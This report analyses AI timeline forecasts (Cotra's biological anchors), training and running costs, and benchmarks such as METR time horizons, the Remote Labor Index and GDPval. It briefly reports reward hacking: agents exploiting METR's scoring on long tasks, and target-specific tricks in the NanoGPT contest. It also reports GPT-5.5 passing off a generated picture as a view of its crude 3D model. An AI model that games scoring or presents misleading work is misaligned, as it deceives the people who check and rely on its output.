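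Kevin Kelly, who rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence, also argued that cost will limit human-like thinking in other materials. He held that only tissue very like the brain's will think very much as people do, and that the closer an imitation comes to such tissue, the cheaper it is by comparison to have a child. Kelly may well be right about close copies, since a simulation of the brain's chemistry would need far more than 10^17 FLOP/s. But an employer pays for finished work and has no use for the chemistry. A child also needs two or three decades of care and schooling before starting a skilled job, whereas a trained program can be copied.

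### Hardware without the program

Robin Hanson, an economist, questioned Moravec's claim that AI improves at the pace of the computers researchers can afford. Moravec's evidence came from chess, vision and speech recognition. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster computers would not supply. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest.

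Moravec answered with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when workstations became fast enough. Ten researchers with the whole budget would have enough computing power in year 14, but couldn't do enough trial and error by then. So he conceded that computing power was not the only input, though he still thought it determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time.

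The hardware forecasts have so far proved much more accurate than the software ones. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by 2005, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17 by 2020, both within Bostrom's dates. Blue Gene/L did not lead to human-level AI, and in 2008 Bostrom still saw no major breakthrough. He had guessed that neuroscience would reveal the brain's basic principles by about 2012. He had also written that backpropagation, a training method that traces each error back through a network to correct its weights, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Laboratories now use it to train networks with billions of weights.

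Hanson was right that fast hardware doesn't supply the program. But in the approach that eventually worked, training extracts much of the program's knowledge from text, images and practice, so much of the software problem became a matter of paying for training compute. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

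### Pricing the training as well

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated training compute. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, and she asked what it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could do that without matching people at everything. Her main formula is

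training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process what a person takes in during one second. She set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. P is the number of weights, about 3 × 10^14 if the model has the same proportions as existing networks. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α estimated from theory and from how data needs have grown with network size.

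H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience the model needs to process to determine whether a change improved its performance. Feedback is immediate when predicting the next word, but might take years when running a company. With F at 10^16, an example lasting 32 seconds takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and one lasting a year takes a million times more. Cotra had no good way to choose between horizon lengths and called this her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges.

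She added three more "anchors", or starting points from biology. The medians below are hers, and the weights come from a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a child's learning up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15 |
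| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 20 |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10 |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10 |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

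The lifetime estimate starts with a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about as much text as a person would read in a hundred lifetimes. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since none of them had produced a transformative model, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

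The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact sets of instructions for building brains, which would be a much smaller search than tuning every connection. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. On this view, it should already have been possible, for a few million dollars, to train a mouse-sized model that picked up new video games as quickly as people do, but no such model existed.

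For evolution, she estimated that roughly 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons appeared. Tiny animals have made up most of the population throughout, so she assumed 10^21 creatures alive at any moment, each with a nematode worm's nervous system running at 10^4 FLOP/s. The product is 10^41 FLOP, which covers only nervous systems. An engineer who repeated the process would also have to simulate the animals' bodies, food and predators.

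Cotra then used three trends to convert the compute requirement into dates. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

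### Whether evolution was lucky

Using evolution as an anchor assumes that a second search of the same size would probably succeed too. Moravec reasoned this way when he told Hanson that natural selection had needed at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures, to produce human intelligence. But we can't infer the odds of success from such a count, because only a species that evolved intelligence can make one. If intelligence appears on only one Earth-like planet in a million, an engineer repeating the search should expect to need a million runs, or 10^47 FLOP instead of 10^41.

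Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem, called an observation selection effect, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They looked for evidence that isn't guaranteed by our own existence. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence in lineages separate from ours, and we would still exist if they had not. Their abilities therefore suggest that many of the steps toward human intelligence evolve fairly easily.

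The timing of evolution also suggests that there were not many very improbable steps between the first nervous systems and human intelligence. On the rare planets where a series of such steps all happened, they would tend to be spread across the whole period in which the planet could support life, but nervous systems appeared on Earth only in the last 600 million years or so of a history lasting billions. Shulman and Bostrom also showed that any estimate of how easily intelligence evolves depends on a disputed question in probability, namely whether one's own existence counts as evidence for theories on which observers are common. If it does, it favours the view that intelligence evolves easily.

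They concluded that a probabilistic version of the argument from evolution still largely holds. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from apes to humans, because no other lineage on Earth has made it. This weakness is a good reason not to treat 10^41 FLOP as a guaranteed upper bound. It matters less for the other anchors, which start from a finished brain and don't depend on how likely evolution was to produce one.

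### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from March 2026, puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022. The retrospective relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which checked the assumptions in Cotra's model, and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, against events since 2020. Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and efficiency roughly tripled each year. Training runs also grew longer, which neither had allowed for. Overall, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold.

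Because growth compounds, an error in the assumed rate can shift a forecast by years. The medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is about 3 × 10^11 times what GPT-3 required. Starting from 2020, steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 21 years, while 10.7-fold growth would take 11. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's estimate moved to 2030.

At the rental price used above for the brain-hour, the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 FLOP would cost about $21 trillion. If efficiency tripled every year for six years, the cost would fall to about $29 billion, though those gains may not apply to such a model.

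Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her model, reasoning that progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress on a transformative task. Later research found that it would understate that progress, because many more efficiency gains remain on the newest and hardest tasks than on an old, easy one.

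The choice of anchor drew the most ridicule but made little difference to the estimates. Astral Codex Ten reports that they barely change if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Nobody can yet say whether that middle anchor is correct. Evidence so far confirms the projected trends in spending and prices and corrects the one in efficiency, but it doesn't measure how much compute a transformative model needs.

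Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant long before 2050. No such method had appeared by the time of the retrospective, and progress had come mostly from larger training runs and steady improvements in algorithms. But he was right that the date was too late, and his reasoning explains why estimates of this kind tend to err in that direction. Cotra estimated only the cost of training one very large model, and any cheaper route that researchers find makes the date earlier. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms of the method but still thought it useful for setting limits on the date.

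## What it has cost to build and run AI systems

Companies' spending shows what existing AI systems cost in practice, whereas estimates based on the brain concern a more capable machine that nobody has built. Companies rarely publish their spending, so Epoch AI estimates it from press reports, share prospectuses and satellite images of data centres.

### Training runs and the research around them

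The development cost that people quote most often is the price of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Anyone who knows how much computation the run took can estimate the price as

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI's low estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is 10^25 FLOP. This would take 11 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and 25 per cent utilisation, meaning that they sustain a quarter of their peak speed in practice. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $22 million.

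For GPT-4.5, a much larger model, Epoch AI had better information about the hardware than about the amount of computation, so it based its estimate on the hardware. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Middle values give a cost of $400 million to $500 million, while the lowest and highest values give $130 million and $1.2 billion.

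The final training run of a released model is a small part of what development costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI based the total on documents for investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research bill spread over "multiple years". It assumed two years and so doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, the share of the final runs would still be only 12 per cent.

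Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these disclosures to repeat the calculation. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which could have been between $5 million and $51 million. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending at all three companies.

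A competitor that already knows which ideas work can skip much of this exploration and get a similar model for far less money. Denain and Wu looked for this effect by comparing two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with OpenAI. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year. Better chips account for most of the difference, because the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023 (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). Individual models can depart from the trend. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took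 less than GPT-4.5.

Total spending on compute, which includes running models for customers, has grown at a similar pace. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

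### The falling price of a fixed ability

By contrast, the cost of running AI systems at any given level of performance has fallen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Over three years, that cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Rougher evidence suggests a similar rate of decline back to November 2021.

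One of the five benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the decline is faster at first because a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Prices also fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than in games, at 7- to 10-fold.

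Other studies also found that the lowest price of reaching a given test score is falling, but their estimates of the rate differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price fell five- to tenfold a year. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that it fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions.

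*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a very different figure. It estimates that the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which companies charge for a model's use. Half of the fall in price came in two months when new models appeared, and the estimated price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of capability built from 64 benchmarks, adapting the methods that statistical agencies use for computers and other products whose quality keeps changing.

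A 40 per cent fall is a factor of 1.7, far less than 13. Much of the gap comes from what each study prices. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always moves to the cheapest model and setting that will do the job. Zhu's index covers the whole range of benchmarked models on sale, including expensive ones. It also prices tokens, so it misses the saving when a newer model needs fewer of them to reach an answer. Zhu tried to price completed tasks as well, but the data were not enough to tell whether prices had risen or fallen, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest way to reach some score. The 13-fold figure therefore applies to buyers who are willing to switch, and doesn't show how fast a typical price list is changing.

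OpenAI's accounts for 2024 give some evidence against another possible explanation for falling prices, that sellers are accepting losses. The company took in about $3.7 billion and spent $1.8 billion on running its models, so customers paid about twice the running cost. Its losses came from development. But this is one company in one year, and the accounts included projections for the final quarter.

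### Why bills at the frontier still rise

The price of a given level of ability falls, but total spending rises because buyers move to more capable models. Zhu found that new models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and that the average posted price of the benchmarked models rose slightly over the period. Customers therefore see a large price fall only if they are content with last year's performance, and see none if they always want the best model.

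The best models also do more work on each problem. Reasoning models such as o3 write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how their accuracy on many tasks keeps improving as users spend more on running them. Reaching the top score can therefore cost more each year even though matching any earlier score costs less. Lower prices also attract more use. If a company spends four times as much on running models while each piece of work costs one-thirteenth as much, it can do 52 times as much of that work.

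AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to examine whether agents are becoming more expensive for the work they do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons had grown from seconds to hours in seven years. Over the same period, by Ord's count, models had grown 4,000-fold in size and were generating about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

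If tasks become three times as long and cost three times as much, the cost of an hour of work stays the same. To account for this, Ord calculated an "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. He used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows as its budget rises. Each curve has a "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest, then flattens until more spending barely lengthens the horizon. Ord placed the start of this plateau where a 10 per cent increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent.

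Each model's lowest hourly cost ranged from 40 cents, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for o3. Hourly costs were far higher near the limit of what each model could do, at $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, many of the longest tasks that models can do will be too expensive for anyone to pay for until prices fall.

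Ord's analysis doesn't establish that the hourly cost is rising. It covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older model, o1, which Ord thought might make them look several times too expensive. Dividing the budget a model needs by its time horizon also tends to overstate the hourly cost, because a larger budget lengthens the measured horizon partly by letting the model finish tasks much longer than the horizon. Suppose a model with a two-hour horizon needs a limit of $240 because it spends that much on an eight-hour task. Dividing $240 by two hours gives $120 an hour, but the eight-hour task cost $30 an hour, and the two-hour tasks may have cost even less. The analysis does make a good case for publishing costs alongside time horizons.

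### What makes a fixed ability cheaper

Better chips explain only part of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score. If that cost falls 13-fold a year while performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, a factor of nearly nine remains unexplained. Arithmetic speed somewhat understates the hardware gain, because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that additional 1.77-fold gain came at no extra cost, hardware would explain a factor of about 2.6 (1.49 × 1.77) and leave a factor of about five.

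Smaller models account for some of the rest. A standard network performs about two operations per weight for every token it reads or writes, so one with a tenth of the weights costs roughly a tenth as much to run. Small models improve through better data, better training methods, and distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

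Developers can trade development cost against running cost. Training compute is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. A developer can train a small network on far more data than the cheapest training plan would use, which raises the one-time cost of training but lowers the cost of every later use. This makes sense for a model that will answer billions of questions.

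Better algorithms reduce the cost of both building and running AI systems, and estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to nearly tenfold. The lower figure covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year, but finds that much of the gain depends on training at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold improvement since GPT-2, which is almost the same yearly rate, and other estimates are closer to threefold.

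The higher figure, nearly tenfold a year, includes gains from what developers do after pretraining, such as further training on worked problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that these methods give another threefold gain each year, which multiplies the threefold gain from pretraining to about ninefold. The post-training estimate is much less certain than the pretraining one because it comes from a developer's informal judgement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids multiplying two estimates by looking for models that match an earlier model's benchmark performance with less training compute. This method measures finished models, but any flaw in the benchmarks carries over into the result.

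None of these rates converts directly into a fall in running costs. If developers split a threefold saving in training evenly between a smaller network and less data, the network shrinks only by a factor of 1.7, the square root of three.

### What could stop further spending

Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. A share that started at 1 per cent would reach 100 per cent within seven years.

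AI companies also need the same chips to serve customers. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The leading labs can still expand for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You (2026) expects that Anthropic and OpenAI may do so quickly over the next few years, but argues that scaling beyond that would require an economic transformation.

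If a final training run cost $400 million in 2024 and the cost kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2029 would cost about $210 billion. If final runs used a tenth of a laboratory's research compute, the laboratory would need about $2 trillion for research compute that year. Epoch AI nonetheless expects present trends to continue through 2030, though not every developer could pay for the last increases.

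Electrical power is more a problem of supply than of price. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even doubling the whole operating bill would add little to the total, so a developer can afford expensive electricity but cannot afford to leave $38 billion of equipment without power. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so if a developer cancels one now, the lost capacity will not show up in figures for computing power until two years later.

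Financing could fail sooner. Cunningham and colleagues list capital as well as power among the possible constraints on compute, and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 made this risk more immediate. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and lenders grow more cautious about projects whose returns depend on future demand. A company that pays for its chips out of current revenue is less exposed than one that relies on new investors. A shortage of money would reduce experiments as well as final training runs. Because experiments use most of the research compute, it would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Existing models would keep their abilities, since the trained weights would still exist and the chips already in place could run them.

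### What a benchmark price leaves out

The price of reaching a benchmark score differs from the price of doing a person's work, which can include checking the answers. GPQA questions come with an answer key, so checking costs nothing. Suppose a company used the same models on similar questions without a key, and paid an expert $1 to check each answer. At 30 cents a question and 75 per cent accuracy, each accepted answer would cost $1.73. At $0.0004 a question and the same accuracy, it would cost $1.33. A 725-fold fall in running cost would therefore have cut the cost per accepted answer by less than a quarter.

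Benchmark scores may overstate the models' abilities. Developers can train on benchmark questions, knowingly or not, and a model that has seen a question may answer it without having the skill it tests. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that hold the capability scale together and found signs consistent with such training in six. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but in some versions of the calculation it roughly halved the estimated fall in prices. Benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly while measuring the gaps between them poorly.

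In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

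## Machines and people compared on the same work

An AI system that performs worse than an employee can still be worth using if its failures are cheap to find and replace. The cost per accepted result, including failed attempts, is (running cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate. This formula assumes that checks are reliable and that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results.

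Suppose a person does a job for $200, while a machine costs $4 per run and succeeds half the time. If checking each attempt costs $30, an accepted result from the machine costs $68 on average, about a third of the person's price. If checking costs $100, the average rises to $208, and the person is cheaper.

In practice, attempts at the same job are not independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If half of all jobs always succeed and the other half always fail, a buyer should try the machine once and give the failures to a person. With $30 of checking, the average job then costs $34 plus half of $200, or $134, so the machine saves $66 a job instead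 of $132. With $100 of checking, the average is $204, so the machine again costs slightly more than a person. The break-even point is the same whether or not attempts are independent, because a single attempt pays for itself whenever it costs less than the success rate times the human price. The formula is therefore still a good guide to whether to use the machine, but it can greatly overstate the savings.

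Some bad work also passes the checks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had scored as successes, because the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. If 16 per cent of accepted results in the $68 example were bad, each good one would cost $81, before counting any harm the bad ones did.

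### Tasks ranked by how long they take people

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

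P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 2025 paper found that horizons at 80 per cent success were about a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then complete 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks. If the curve held that far, the model would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 per cent, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

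In March 2025, the leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of about 50 minutes, and METR's paper put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months. Metavert gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158 days.

By early 2026, few tasks were still hard enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones.

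METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between individual people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could become 17 or 92 hours.

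Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for a machine rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked on the chart.

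### The budget up to which a machine is the better buy

A time horizon doesn't include what the machine or the person costs. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for problems where the aim is to improve a number. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the researchers on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

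METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. To price human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements. These took roughly 140 hours and together made training 9.8 per cent faster, or about 14 hours for each percentage point. An AI judge estimated effort from the code at about 16 hours per point, after a correction for its tendency to guess too low. At $150 an hour, METR settled on a cost of $2,500 per 1 per cent.

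Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, each with up to $10,000 for model use and chip time. When a solution seemed faster, METR reran it more than 40 times to separate real gains from noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, a gain equal to one or two typical human contributions. People had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the whole contest.

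Running an agent twice doesn't double its gain, even if it beats a person on a $1,000 budget. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement. It compares the work to picking apples, where an agent quickly strips the branches it can reach and more money doesn't help it reach higher ones. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, but only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed gain, because some of it came from tricks that fitted the exact target and would break elsewhere.

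The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The test may have underestimated the agents, since experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets and METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste. The agents' results could also be inflated if their models trained on this contest, and developers don't disclose whether they did. The test measured agents working alone, but a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The measure will stop working if agents keep finding improvements as steadily as people do, because the two cost curves will then never cross.

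### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

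The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the increase comes from better working conditions. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking the work. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would bring that down to $363, which is more than a $200 commission pays but much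 less than a $2,000 one does.

Checking these projects takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human evaluators' rate. But it passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture in place of a view of its crude 3D model. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

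Time horizons are a poor measure of this kind of work, because success rates on the index don't fall as projects take people longer. In mid-2026 the models still couldn't transcribe music, which takes a skilled person little time, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, tests shorter pieces of office work, and models do much better on it. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI later reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4.

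A GDPval task took a professional about seven hours and cost $361 on average, while an expert's review of the model's work cost $86 and a run of GPT-5 less than a dollar. GPT-5 won or tied 39 per cent of the time, so an accepted result cost about $220. That is about 40 per cent less than the professional's work, even though the run itself was several hundred times cheaper. If a model won or tied 83 per cent of the time at the same costs, an accepted result would cost about $105.

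Both tests use almost the same standard, which is work at least as good as a professional's. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's models met it in more than four-fifths of GDPval comparisons but only about one-sixteenth of the freelance projects. Most GDPval tasks require a single document or spreadsheet and come with the material needed to make it. A freelance project can require several files in specialised software, and one bad file can ruin the delivery. So whether a model counts as human-level on professional work depends heavily on which work the test includes.

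### From open theorems to building sites

AI has produced mathematical results that no person had managed. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI also gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them.

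That is a success rate of about 9 per cent, which is low for office work. But an open problem is one that no person has yet solved, and a computer can check a fully formal proof for almost nothing. If an attempt cost $100 and checking were free, each advance would cost about $1,100. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. The rest needed expert readers, and the company withdrew three of those manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

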